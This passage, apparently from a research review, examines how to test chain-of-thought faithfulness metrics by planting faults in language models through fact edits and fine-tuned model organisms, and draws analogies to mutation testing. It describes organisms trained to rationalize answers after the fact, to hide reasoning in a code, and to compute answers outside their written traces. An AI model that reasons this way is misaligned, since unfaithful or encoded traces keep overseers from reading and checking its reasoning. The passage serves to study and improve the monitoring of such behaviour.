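| Sense | Non-dependence: on affected prompts the answer ignores the written step |
| Mechanism | A fixed random 30% of prompts go to a network that computes the answer from the prompt |
| Size | m = 0.3, confirmed by altering steps in the finished model |
| Expected reading | INR between about 0.28 and 0.34; no change in the verdict of a judge who only reads the traces |

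The mechanism needs its own entry because models with the same sense of fault can behave differently. A model in the mixed phase and a model that skips on some prompts both depart from stepwise reasoning, but INR should be near its floor for the first and well above it for the second. This entry will be harder to fill in accurately for a large language model, where the experimenter edits a stored fact or fine-tunes the whole network.

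The experimenter has to write down the expected reading in advance, including its direction. When Wang and colleagues swapped two expressions, RIR₁ went from 0 to 1.00, and someone who saw only the result could have explained either number plausibly. The experimenter should also write down which metrics should not change. If both networks in the invented model write equally good steps, the traces contain no clue to the fault, so a judge who reads them and misses it has made no error. A judge who does report a fault is reacting to something else.

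Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose a similar discipline for claims about overseeing models. For each claim, researchers would state the property it concerns, the material they examined, and whether the evidence supports each link in the argument, fails to support it, or leaves it as an assumption. One of the paper's experiments shows why this is needed. A panel of three language models rated another model's analyses of security flaws in code, with the code and the reference answer in view. The panel's exact ratings of DeepSeek-14B's analyses were right 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. The panel did poorly, but this isn't evidence that the traces were unfaithful, because an analysis can be compared with a reference answer whether or not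 it is an honest record of the model's reasoning.

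## Planting faults in language models by editing facts and by fine-tuning

Experimenters can't control everything a large language model learns, as they can with a three-layer network trained on arithmetic, so they plant faults in an existing model. They can change a fact that the model uses, or fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of examples that contain the fault.

### Same answer, different reason

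Zaman and Srivastava plant faults by editing facts in a model. For example, an experimenter replaces Paris with Berlin as the capital of France in one copy of the model, and with London in another. Both copies then answer no to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the Berlin copy and unfaithful for the London copy.

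To test a metric, the experimenter uses it to score both explanations for the Berlin copy. A good metric gives the Berlin explanation the higher score. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, and random scores would give 0.5. Both explanations support the same answer in nearly the same words, so a metric can't succeed by rewarding length, good writing or correctness.

The benchmark has four tasks:

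| Task | Example question | Reason in one copy | Reason in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a lawyer | She is a researcher |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? | Both cities are capitals | Both are cities in those countries |
| Object counting | How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits? | Grape and kiwifruit are | Countertop and kiwifruit are |
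| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 3, Eastwood has 7 | Baldwin has 4, Eastwood has 7 |

In the analogy task, only the copy with altered capitals can serve as the test model, because the explanation about capitals is unfaithful only to that copy. Paris is a city in France in both copies, so the explanation about cities is faithful to both.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a fact by stating the new one in the prompt, for instance that Rihanna is a lawyer, and telling the model to use it. They chose this method over MEMIT, which rewrites specific weights, because it copes better with multi-step reasoning. They also supplied the explanations themselves instead of using the model's own, since a model may not mention the edited fact when it explains its answer.

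The benchmark tested six metrics on two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the metrics edit a trace: truncation, mistake insertion, paraphrasing and filler. The other two were CC-SHAP and simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. An earlier version of the paper included a seventh metric, which inserts a random word into the question and checks whether the model's new explanation mentions that word. Because this metric needs the model to write a new explanation, it can't score one supplied by the experimenter. The hint test, one of the most widely used faithfulness metrics, has the same problem, so this benchmark can't evaluate it.

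### How a sign reversed the verdict

In the earlier version, released in February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics often did no better than guessing. In fact-checking, the filler test scored 0.824 on Qwen but only 0.280 on Gemma. Paraphrasing, the most reliable metric, beat chance in only 5 of 8 measurements (four tasks on two models). No metric beat chance on the multi-hop questions.

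In the published version, from November 2025, paraphrasing no longer leads, and the filler test is clearly the best metric. It beats chance on every task with both models, including the multi-hop questions, where no other metric clearly beats chance with both models.

| Task | Model | Filler, earlier | Filler, published | Paraphrasing, earlier | Paraphrasing, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
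| Fact-checking | Qwen | 0.824 | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.556 |
| Fact-checking | Gemma | 0.280 | 0.893 | 0.563 | 0.525 |
| Analogy | Qwen | 0.554 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.535 |
| Analogy | Gemma | 0.551 | 0.810 | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| Object counting | Qwen | 0.432 | 0.630 | 0.609 | 0.425 |
| Object counting | Gemma | 0.266 | 0.843 | 0.581 | 0.385 |
| Multi-hop | Qwen | 0.515 | 0.682 | 0.510 | 0.448 |
| Multi-hop | Gemma | 0.470 | 0.585 | 0.535 | 0.525 |

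Much of the difference comes from how the two versions score a change in probability. Both measure the probability of the model's answer before and after corrupting the explanation. The earlier version used the absolute size of the change, so a rise counted the same as a fall. The published version uses the signed change, so a rise gives a negative score. For paraphrasing, where a small change suggests faithfulness, each version subtracts its measure of the change from 1. Zaman and Srivastava note that the choice between absolute and signed change has a large effect on the results. They prefer the signed score because a model that becomes more confident without an explanation was not relying on it.

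Ignoring the sign of a score can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose the prompt says that Rihanna is a lawyer. After the faithful explanation, which also says she is a lawyer, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.97. After the unfaithful one, which says she is a researcher, it gives "no" 0.80. With dots in place of either explanation, it gives "no" 0.90. The signed scores are 0.07 for the faithful explanation and −0.10 for the unfaithful one, so the faithful explanation correctly ranks higher. The absolute scores are 0.07 and 0.10, which wrongly rank the unfaithful explanation higher.

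Such a rise occurred in one object-counting question from the paper, where replacing a correct explanation with dots raised the probability of the answer from 0.85 to 0.95. The versions also treat ties differently, but this can't explain the Gemma result in fact-checking. Even if every pair that the filler test failed to rank correctly had been a tie, counting ties as half would have raised 0.280 only to 0.64, still below the published figure of 0.893.

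The reversal is nearly complete on Qwen-2.5-72B, the largest model. In object counting, the filler test's diagnosticity rose from 0.084 to 0.903, while paraphrasing's fell from 0.936 to 0.137. Anyone who chose paraphrasing based on the earlier version would have a metric that now ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

### What the winning metric measures on these pairs

The filler test's success has a less flattering explanation. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced each character of the explanation with three dots. They also tried replacing the whole explanation with a single set of three dots, and that usually worked better. In this version, the corrupted text is identical for both members of a pair. Write p for the probability of the answer after each text:

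score(faithful) − score(unfaithful)
= [p(faithful) − p(dots)] − [p(unfaithful) − p(dots)]
= p(faithful) − p(unfaithful)

If both explanations lead to the same top answer, the dots cancel out, so the corruption does not affect the ranking. The test then ranks a pair correctly whenever the model is more confident after the faithful explanation than after the unfaithful one.

The published results fit this derivation. Zaman and Srivastava tried dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and pilcrows as the single filler. With Qwen, all five gave a diagnosticity of 0.948 in fact-checking and 0.786 on analogies. Zaman and Srivastava think the small effect of filler type suggests that the models respond similarly to different symbols. But for a single filler, the arithmetic would produce nearly the same result even if the models responded quite differently. In the main version, the number of dots depends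 on the explanation's length, so the cancellation is only approximate.

Once the dots cancel, only a comparison between the explanation and the prompt is left. The unfaithful explanation describes Rihanna as a researcher, contradicting the prompt, in which she is a lawyer, and a model may well be less confident after reading a contradiction. That is useful information about the pair, but an ordinary trace has no second explanation to compare it with. The dots therefore don't cancel when the filler test is applied to it, and a diagnosticity of 0.948 gives little assurance about its score.

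The benchmark also plants a different fault from the one that most of these metrics target. Its unfaithful explanations give the wrong reason for an answer, whereas truncation and filler are meant to detect answers that don't depend on the explanation. The benchmark labels an explanation unfaithful based on where it came from, but once the experimenter inserts it before the answer, the model's answer may depend on it. If it does, a dependence test that gives a high score is right by its own standard, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. Low diagnosticity on these pairs is therefore weak evidence against using a metric to find models that ignore their traces.

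Truncation can also garble the text. Zaman and Srivastava kept only the first third of the explanation's characters, which often cut it off in the middle of a word. In one example, the prompt contained the statement that the baseball pitcher Satchel Paige plays hurling, and the question was whether he plays baseball. When they cut the explanation to "Satchel Paige profess", the probability of "no" fell from 0.96 to 0.05, although the hurling statement was still in the prompt. This gives a faithfulness score of 0.91, but some of the fall may come from the broken text. When they cut at grammatical boundaries instead, the gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on every task except analogy.

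### Explanations from the model, edited weights and larger models

The benchmark's labels are most secure when the experimenter writes the explanations, but people want to use faithfulness metrics on text that a model wrote. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the experiment with Qwen's own explanations, and the filler test fell to chance:

| Task | Filler, written explanations | Filler, Qwen's own explanations |
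|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.828 | 0.485 |
| Analogy | 0.561 | 0.495 |
| Object counting | 0.630 | 0.528 |
| Multi-hop | 0.682 | 0.507 |

Paraphrasing now scored highest, at 0.596 in fact-checking and 0.670 on multi-hop questions. They report that the difference between written and generated explanations is not statistically significant, and they recommend written ones because they take fewer resources and are more consistent. But the average for their best metric dropped from 0.675 to 0.504. They found that Qwen's own explanations often left out the edited fact in the analogy and object-counting tasks, so some pairs may have had no difference to detect. However, the largest drop was in fact-checking, where they don't report this problem.

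They also used MEMIT instead of the line in the prompt, so that the explanation no longer visibly contradicted the prompt. With Qwen, the filler test then scored 0.498 in fact-checking, 0.768 on analogies and 0.496 in object counting. The fact-checking result means little, because a separate check suggested that MEMIT's edits often failed there. In object counting, the same check suggested that MEMIT's edits worked better than the prompt edits had, yet the filler test's score still fell from 0.630 to chance. That drop would be expected if the test had been detecting a contradiction with the prompt, though the rise on analogies fits this explanation less well.

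Scores showed no clear trend with model size. Zaman and Srivastava compared instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. As size increased, the filler test's score went from 0.663 to 0.942 and then 0.903 in object counting, but fell from 0.934 to 0.358 and then 0.218 on analogies. The larger two models were compressed to save memory, so size was not the only difference. Instruction tuning seems to matter as much as size. At 7 billion parameters, the filler test scored 0.828 in fact-checking on the Qwen model used in the main experiments and 0.578 on the instruction-tuned one.

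A diagnosticity score is therefore specific to the combination of metric, scoring rule, model and type of explanation tested. The filler test came first in this benchmark, but that is not a good enough reason to pick it for a new model.

### Training a model to have the fault

Fine-tuning can plant a fault in how the model uses its trace, which is closer to what people worry about. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, built three model organisms, which are models trained to show a fault so that researchers can try detection methods on them. They trained each one from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples per task. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

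The post-hoc organism generates reasoning for an answer it already has. Its prompt contains the correct answer and an instruction to write plausible reasoning that supports it. Its training examples contain ordinary, correct traces.

The encoded organism writes its reasoning in a code. In a task to find the largest island on a grid, the digit 2 becomes "salmon", an island becomes a "reef" and its area becomes a "reef-span". The logic of the trace is intact, but a reader without the codebook can't easily follow it.

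The internalized organism writes reasoning about a topic unrelated to the question. For example, a question about binary strings is followed by reasoning about calendar dates and then the right answer to the original question. If the organism learns to answer correctly, it must be working out the answer internally, through computation that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

As a control, Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on the unaltered traces. They call this model healthy but accept that nobody can verify this. They assume that the base model had no serious fault and that training on correct traces didn't make its reasoning worse.

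They chose tasks on which a model got less than 20% right without a trace and more than 90% with one:

| Task | What the model has to find | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alternation | The fewest swaps that make a binary string alternate | 18% | 100% |
| Calendar arithmetic | Business days between dates, or a date some days away | 15% | 93% |
| Largest island | The largest connected area of 1s in a grid | 18% | 92.5% |

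This choice addresses Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that a test of dependence assumes the model needs its trace. The control does need its trace on these tasks, so removing the trace should matter. The accuracies come from another model, Qwen3-4B, and measuring them on OLMo would have been better.

### Three metrics and their expected readings

Each metric changes the trace in one way and compares the probability of the model's answer before and after. Liu and colleagues let the model write a trace and an answer, and call the answer's probability p_orig. They then remove the trace, paraphrase it, or replace it with irrelevant text, and measure the probability of the same answer again:

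Necessity = (log p_orig − log p_removed) / −(log p_orig + log p_removed)

Paraphrasability = (log p_paraphrased − log p_orig) / −(log p_paraphrased + log p_orig)

Substantivity = (log p_orig − log p_replaced) / −(log p_orig + log p_replaced)

All three metrics lie between −1 and 1, and higher is healthier. Necessity is near 1 if the answer becomes very unlikely without the trace, and 0 if removing the trace makes no difference. Substantivity works the same way, except that the trace is replaced with irrelevant text. Paraphrasability has the opposite sign, because a healthy trace should survive rewording. It is 0 if the paraphrase makes no difference and approaches −1 if the paraphrase makes the answer very unlikely.

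Liu and colleagues wrote down what each organism should score:

| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Positive | 0 | Positive |
| Post-hoc organism | 0 | No prediction | No prediction |
| Encoded organism | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalized organism | Positive | 0 | 0 |

The internalized organism should still score positive on Necessity because each extra word gives the network more computation, even when the word is irrelevant. Without a trace, the model has to answer immediately.

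Stating the whole pattern in advance is the best feature of this design. A metric that drops for only one organism can help identify the fault, whereas a metric that drops for every organism would show only that something was wrong with the model.

### Results over the course of training

Liu and colleagues measured each organism before training and at four checkpoints. They compared it with the control using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive d means the organism scored lower (less healthy) than the control.

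As training went on, the metric predicted to detect each organism increasingly separated it from the control: Necessity for the post-hoc organism, Paraphrasability for the encoded one, and Substantivity for the internalized one.

Substantivity should have been about the same for the encoded organism and the control, but at the last checkpoint d was still negative on the island task and positive on the calendar task. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer training might be needed.

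The Paraphrasability signal was strongest early in training and then faded, most visibly on the island task. The metric could therefore seem weak if tested only on the finished organism and strong if tested on an early checkpoint, which is why Liu and colleagues recommend measuring throughout training. The signal may have faded because the metric became less sensitive or because the organism came to rely less on its code. Telling these apart would require a separate measure of how much the organism relied on the code at each checkpoint.

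The Paraphrasability signal is also small in absolute terms. When Liu and colleagues varied the paraphrasing model and its instructions, the encoded organism's average score ranged from −0.020 to −0.048, on a scale that goes down to −1. If the original answer had a probability of 0.90, a score of −0.048 would mean that it still had a probability of 0.89 after the paraphrase. The direction was the same in all three set-ups, but the score should have fallen much further if the answer depended heavily on the code. The paraphraser may have left many of the code words in place, or the organism may have relied on the code only slightly.

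Both the encoded and the internalized organism had trouble staying accurate, which Liu and colleagues offer as a partial explanation for the untidy readings. This is a serious problem for the internalized organism. A model mostly fails these tasks without a relevant trace, so it is very difficult to train one to write an irrelevant trace and still answer correctly. If training fails, the organism may write an irrelevant trace about calendars and then guess the answer.

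Substantivity doesn't distinguish that guess from hidden reasoning, because it uses the probability of whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. A model that guesses after one irrelevant text will probably guess in much the same way after another, so it will score near 0, the result predicted in the table for internalized reasoning. One could limit the analysis to questions that the organism answers correctly, and to checkpoints where its accuracy is well above the 15% to 18% that a model reaches with no trace.

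### Why Necessity saturates

Necessity is hard to read as a quantity, because it depends on the ratio of two logarithms. If r = log p_removed / log p_orig, then

Necessity = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

A few invented probabilities show the effect:

| Probability with the trace | Probability without it | Fall | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
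| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.82 |

In the top row, the trace makes an unlikely answer nearly certain, and the score is 0.91. In the third row, the model would have given the same answer without the trace, yet the score is still 0.83. A fall from 0.50 to 0.10 scores lower than either.

This is because −log p is roughly the probability of giving a different answer when p is close to 1. When p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, that probability rises from 1% to 10%, so r is about 10 and Necessity is above 0.8. All larger increases fall in the remaining fifth of the scale.

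This could even give the post-hoc organism a high Necessity score when a low one is expected. With the correct answer in its prompt, the organism may be almost certain with or without a trace. If the probability is 0.9999 with the trace and 0.999 without it, Necessity is 0.82, although the trace is practically useless. The organism did score lower than the control, but averages over many questions may hide such cases. A Necessity of 0.8 therefore isn't evidence that a trace mattered much unless the two probabilities are reported with it. The difference between the two probabilities, which Zaman and Srivastava used, doesn't have this problem.

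### Faults that fit their metrics

The most important objection to the design is that each fault is nearly the reverse of the operation that its metric performs.

| Organism | How the experimenter plants the fault | What the matching metric does |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Puts the answer in the prompt, so the model doesn't need a trace | Removes the trace and leaves the answer in the prompt |
| Encoded | Trains the model to put information into unusual word choices | Changes the word choices |
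| Internalized | Trains the model to answer after reasoning about another task | Replaces the trace with reasoning about another task |

The post-hoc row is the clearest case. When Liu and colleagues remove the trace to compute Necessity, the prompt still states the correct answer and tells the organism not to reason, so the organism can copy the answer. A low Necessity score then shows only that a language model can copy a number from its prompt, not that Necessity would detect a model that had reached an answer internally and then rationalized it.

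For the internalized organism, the metric replaces one irrelevant trace with another of the kind it learned to write, which is the most familiar edit it could receive. The control has never had to answer after such text, so its answer may change partly because the text is unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that removing or replacing a trace may take some models further from their training than others and inflate their scores. They are discussing differences between model families, but the same problem could widen the gap between the organism and the control here.

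The prompts also differ. The encoded organism receives the whole codebook and a worked example, and the internalized organism is told to reason about an unrelated task. The control is only asked to think step by step. Liu and colleagues use these same prompts when they measure p_orig, so the organisms are told to show the fault during the test. Their separation from the control grew during fine-tuning, so training also contributed. A control with the same prompt but no fault-inducing training would show how much training contributed.

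The experiment is still useful as a minimum requirement. It is like planting a software bug in a line that a particular test was written to check. If the test misses the bug, the test is broken. But a high mutation score from such bugs is weak evidence that the tests would catch bugs planted by someone who hadn't looked at the tests. Liu and colleagues warn that a trace may be unfaithful even when none of their three faults is found, and that their metrics don't apply to models that reason in internal vectors instead of text.

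### Planting a fault independently of the metric

An independent fault would come from a mechanism unrelated to removing, rewording or replacing a trace. The experimenter would choose the mechanism before choosing the metrics.

The most useful test for Necessity would address Parcalabescu and Frank's objection by comparing two models that can both answer without a trace, only one of which uses its trace. Necessity would probably be low for both, a false alarm for the model that uses its trace. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't reveal this error because they chose tasks that a model can't do without a trace. But models can answer many everyday questions directly, so the error could be common in practice.

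Researchers could try to build such a pair with the noise method that Wang and colleagues used on small arithmetic models. They would first train a language model to solve the island task directly, until its accuracy without a trace is high, and then make two copies. Training one copy with errors in some of the traces would reward ignoring the trace, and training the other with errors in some of the questions would reward following it. Nobody has shown that this works in a large model, and the noise thresholds in the arithmetic models suggest that it would take several attempts.

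The experimenter would then alter a step in each copy's trace and check that only the second copy changes its answer. This check uses a different operation from Necessity, so it can serve as the standard for judging Necessity, but not for judging the mistake-insertion test, which uses almost the same operation as the check.

Evidence from inside the network could help label post-hoc organisms. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied how information flows through language models during controlled arithmetic tasks, to find out whether the answer is fixed before the trace begins and how strongly the trace then affects it. If internal evidence showed that a post-hoc organism had fixed its answer before starting the trace, the label would no longer depend on editing the trace, and the prompt wouldn't have to contain the answer. A low Necessity score would then be a real detection.

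## Checking that a planted fault had an effect

When a metric doesn't detect a planted fault, the metric may have missed a real fault, or the planting may have failed and left nothing to find. The metric's output is the same in both cases, but only a missed fault counts against it. Software testers have faced this ambiguity for decades, because a mutant that survives every test may behave exactly like the original program.

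### Equivalent and stubborn mutants

In *Cerebro*, Garg, Ojdanic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a function, max, that returns the largest of three integers. They made 11 mutants of it, two of which are equivalent. Both equivalent mutants change a comparison, and so does a third mutant, M3. The tests max(2, 0, 1), max(1, 0, 2) and max(0, 2, 1) kill none of these three, so they don't distinguish M3 from the equivalent mutants. A fourth test, max(1, 2, 0), kills M3, but no test can kill the other two.

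Testers call a mutant like M3 stubborn because it is hard to kill but not equivalent. Stubborn mutants are the most useful because they expose gaps in the tests, and a tester who discards every survivor as "probably equivalent" loses them.

No general procedure can separate the two kinds, so computer scientists call the problem undecidable. Any program that needs no input can be given a last line that prints 1, and a mutant can print 2 there instead. The two versions produce different output only if the program reaches that line. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

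*Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, by Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, divides the partial remedies into two kinds. Some methods detect equivalent mutants directly. Others reduce the problem, either by generating fewer equivalent mutants or by estimating which surviving mutants are likely to be killable, for instance by checking whether the mutation changes which parts of the program run. The paper's own method is of the first kind. It compiles the original and the mutant and discards the mutant if the machine code is identical. It never discards a killable mutant, but it finds only about 30% of the equivalent ones.

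Human judgment is also unreliable. In a 1980 experiment that Papadakis and colleagues describe, testers judged 25 killable and 25 equivalent mutants and were right about 80% of the time. They mistook an equivalent mutant for a killable one in 12% of cases and made the opposite mistake in 8%. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a newer remedy, in which a language-model agent checks each mutant for equivalence before the system tries to kill it. Some equivalent mutants still get through, but engineers at Meta never see them because they review only tests that have already killed a mutant.

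Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39% of all mutants. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (2024), Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues spent over 160 hours inspecting 1,992 Java mutants by hand and estimated a median of 2.97% across seven projects. The estimates differ partly because some mutation rules produce many more equivalent mutants than others.

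Kushigian and colleagues also had to decide what a test may observe. They chose to call a mutant equivalent if it returned the right value but took ten times as long. Anyone who plants a fault in a language model has to make a similar choice. If "no effect" means that the traces and answers look the same as before, a model that has learned to ignore its trace could count as an equivalent mutant, even though that is the fault the experimenter wanted to plant.

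Equivalent mutants lower the mutation score. Suppose a test suite kills 60 of 100 mutants, and 20 of the 100 are equivalent:

raw score = 60 / 100 = 60%

corrected score = 60 / (100 − 20) = 75%

Only 20 of the 40 survivors are real misses. The other 20 are equivalent mutants, which make up just a fifth of all the mutants here. Their share of the survivors grows as the tests improve. In an example from Kushigian and colleagues, only 5% of the mutants are equivalent, but the suite kills 80% of all mutants, so equivalent mutants make up 25% of the survivors. Similarly, a large share of a good faithfulness metric's apparent misses may be faults that never took effect.

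### Trace edits that change nothing

Metrics that edit a trace have the same problem. In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic task, one random replacement in 97 leaves the step unchanged, so about ten edits across 1,000 prompts do nothing. This is easy to correct for, or to prevent by excluding the original number from the draw.

Redundant steps are a harder problem, because they may be more common in faithful traces. Angdembay and colleagues compared step-deletion scores with human labels on traces that reached the right answer. Traces judged faithful averaged 0.230 and those judged to be after-the-fact rationalizations averaged 0.405, although a higher score is supposed to indicate faithfulness. They suggest this is likely because a model that really solved the problem can work out its answer again when a step is missing, while a model that rationalized a fixed answer can't recover as easily.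 If so, the deletions that have no effect are mostly in the faithful traces. This error always biases the comparison in the same direction, so averaging over more traces wouldn't remove it.

*Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) describes a distinction from software testing that applies here. A test kills a mutant weakly if the program's state differs immediately after the changed code runs, and strongly if the final output differs. Later computation can mask the first difference before it reaches the output. Deleting a step that the model then works out again is like a weak kill without a strong one, and a metric based only on the final answer will show no effect. Letting the model continue after the deletion, as Macar and colleagues did, would show whether the missing result comes back.

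### Model edits that fail

Zaman and Srivastava used perplexity to test whether their edits had worked. Perplexity is lower for text that a model rates as more probable, so after a successful edit, the explanation that matches the new fact should have lower perplexity than the one that doesn't. This was true of nearly every pair of explanations in fact-checking, with the next highest shares in object counting and multi-hop questions. It was true of fewer than half the pairs in the analogy task, which they attribute to a conflict between the edits and widely known facts about the capitals of countries.

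A result under 50% is worrying for a benchmark whose labels are correct only if the edits worked, but the check may miss some successful edits because perplexity also depends on wording. In the analogy task, "Paris is the capital of France" is so familiar that it might have lower perplexity than "Paris is a city in France" even after a successful edit. Suppose the unedited model gives the first sentence a perplexity of 8 and the second 14, and the edit changes these to 11 and 12. The check would count this pair as a failure, although the edit moved both perplexities in the right direction. Comparing each pair with the unedited model would fix this.

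Low perplexity also doesn't show that the model uses the new fact. A model may assign low perplexity to "Rihanna is a lawyer" because the prompt has just stated it, and still answer questions about her from what it learned in training. Asking questions that depend on the edited fact would be a better test. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that other researchers have built such tests for edited models, but say that making them for these four tasks would have taken too much work.

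Angdembay and colleagues checked a different kind of planted fault, an unacknowledged hint. They collected mathematics problems that a model got wrong without a hint but right with one, and labelled the trace hint-induced if it never mentioned the hint. This gave 185 hint-induced traces from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B.

Random sampling weakens this check, because a model may get a problem wrong by chance. When Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama its 185 problems again without the hint, it solved 59%. It failed two fresh attempts in a row on only 47 (25%). Qwen did so on 20 of its 70 problems (29%).

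So for most of these problems, the model didn't need the hint. If the hint never made a right answer less likely, at most about 41% of Llama's changed answers depended on it. The hint may still have influenced some of the others, since a model may copy an answer it could have worked out, but we can't tell from the label. Angdembay and colleagues say the label records what happened in two sampled attempts, and they don't claim that the model couldn't solve the problem.

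They also repeated their analysis on the problems that the model failed again in two further attempts. This is a sensible check, but two attempts are not many. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, it will fail both attempts with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It takes 14 attempts to bring the probability of failing every one below 5%.

Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell hint-induced traces from genuine ones. It did better on the strictly filtered subset, which they consider consistent with cleaner labels. But the genuine traces came from problems the model had solved on its first attempt, so keeping only the hardest hinted problems also widens the difference in difficulty between the two groups, and the probe may partly have responded to that difference.

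An alternative is to keep every problem and measure the size of the hint's effect on each. The experimenter asks each question 20 times with the hint and 20 times without it. If the model chooses the hinted option 19 times with the hint and 3 times without it, the hint had a large effect. If the counts are 19 and 16, the effect was small, and a trace that omits the hint may be leaving out very little.

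### What failed faults do to a score

Suppose a metric ranks 90% of pairs correctly when the labels are right, but 20% of the edits failed. Its measured diagnosticity depends on how those edits failed.

If a failed edit leaves no difference in faithfulness between the two explanations, the metric is right half the time on those pairs:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

If a failed edit instead makes the explanation labelled unfaithful the faithful one, the labels are reversed. The benchmark then marks the metric wrong whenever it is right:

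0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Higher failure rates do more damage:

| Edits that failed | Measured score if failed pairs are coin flips | Measured score if their labels are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 55% | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Coin-flip labels pull every metric's score towards 0.5 but leave the ranking of metrics the same, at least if they affect all metrics equally. Reversed labels can also change the ranking. At a failure rate of 55%, a metric that is right 90% of the time would score 0.46, lower than the 0.49 scored by a metric that is right only 60% of the time.

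If the perplexity check is a fair guide to the analogy task's failure rate, which is doubtful, the task could be in this range, and a diagnosticity below 0.5 would then be weak evidence about the metric. But failed edits can't explain all the poor scores that Zaman and Srivastava reported. Their check suggested that edits worked better in larger models, yet the metrics did not improve consistently with model size.

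With a good estimate of the failure rate, one can correct the measured score for failed edits, assuming they score 0.5 on average, like coin flips. If f is the share of edits that failed and D is the measured score, the score on successful edits is (D − 0.5f) / (1 − f). For D = 0.82 and f = 0.2, this gives 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.90. Checking each edit and removing the failures is safer because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

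### Testing for an effect in a noisy system

Two training runs on the same data can give different models, so a difference between a faulty model and its control may be due to chance. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, when they planted 4,096 faults in small transformers. The faults were programming errors, such as setting some weights to zero or breaking the mask that stops a model from using later tokens.

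They began with a structural check. For faults planted by changing weights, they confirmed that only the intended weights differed from the original, and by the intended amount. This check takes little effort and catches mistakes in the planting code, but it can't show that the change affected the model's behaviour.

Jahan and colleagues then trained a clean model and a faulty one from each of five random seeds. A seed fixes random training choices, such as the order of the examples, so using the same seed for both models removes some of the noise. If the faulty model did consistently worse, they counted the mutant as "killed", meaning that they had confirmed the fault before trying any diagnostic tool on it.

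They used a sign-flip test to judge consistency. Suppose the clean model's accuracy is higher by 4, 3, 5, 2 and 1 percentage points on the five seeds, a total of 15. If the fault had no effect, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. That gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations of plus and minus signs, and only the all-plus combination has a total of 15 or more. The p-value is the share of combinations with a total at least as large as the observed one, which is 1/32, or about 0.031.

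Now suppose the last difference is −1, which lowers the total to 13. The all-plus combination still gives 15, so two combinations reach at least 13 and the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.063, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. So with five seeds, a fault passes only if all five differences go in the expected direction.

Small faults will often fail this test. If a fault has the expected effect in 80% of training runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of five out of five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the test would miss this real fault about two times out of three. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a fault had no effect. More seeds help. With ten, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,024, so a fault can still pass if one run shows a small difference in the wrong direction.

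The test also passes about one in 32 faults that had no effect, purely by chance, so about 128 of the 4,096 would pass even if none had worked. Jahan and colleagues ran the test on pairs of clean models too, to estimate how often ordinary training noise would look like a fault.

Jahan and colleagues confirmed 1,598 of 1,955 faults (81.7%) in encoder models, which they trained to classify text, and 1,180 of 2,141 (55.1%) in decoder models, which predict the next word. They discarded the other 1,318 because they couldn't be sure of the labels. Discarding them was reasonable, but it makes the benchmark easier. They point out that some faults clearly change a transformer's internal behaviour while barely affecting its accuracy. A test based on performance is likely to remove those faults.

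For planted unfaithfulness, the experimenter should apply the sign-flip test to the behaviour that the fault is meant to change, such as how often the answer stays the same when a step is altered. Accuracy would usually be the wrong measure. One of Wang and colleagues' arithmetic models became more accurate once it had learned to skip its reasoning step. A test that requires the faulty model to do worse would reject this fault, although the model's answers clearly did not depend on that step.

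The test also needs several trained models. Running one faulty model and one control on thousands of prompts measures those two models precisely, but it can't show whether the same training would produce the fault again.

### Why the metric can't certify the fault

The experimenter needs to confirm a planted fault with a check other than the metric under test. If they keep only the faults that the metric detects, the metric will score 100% however bad it is.

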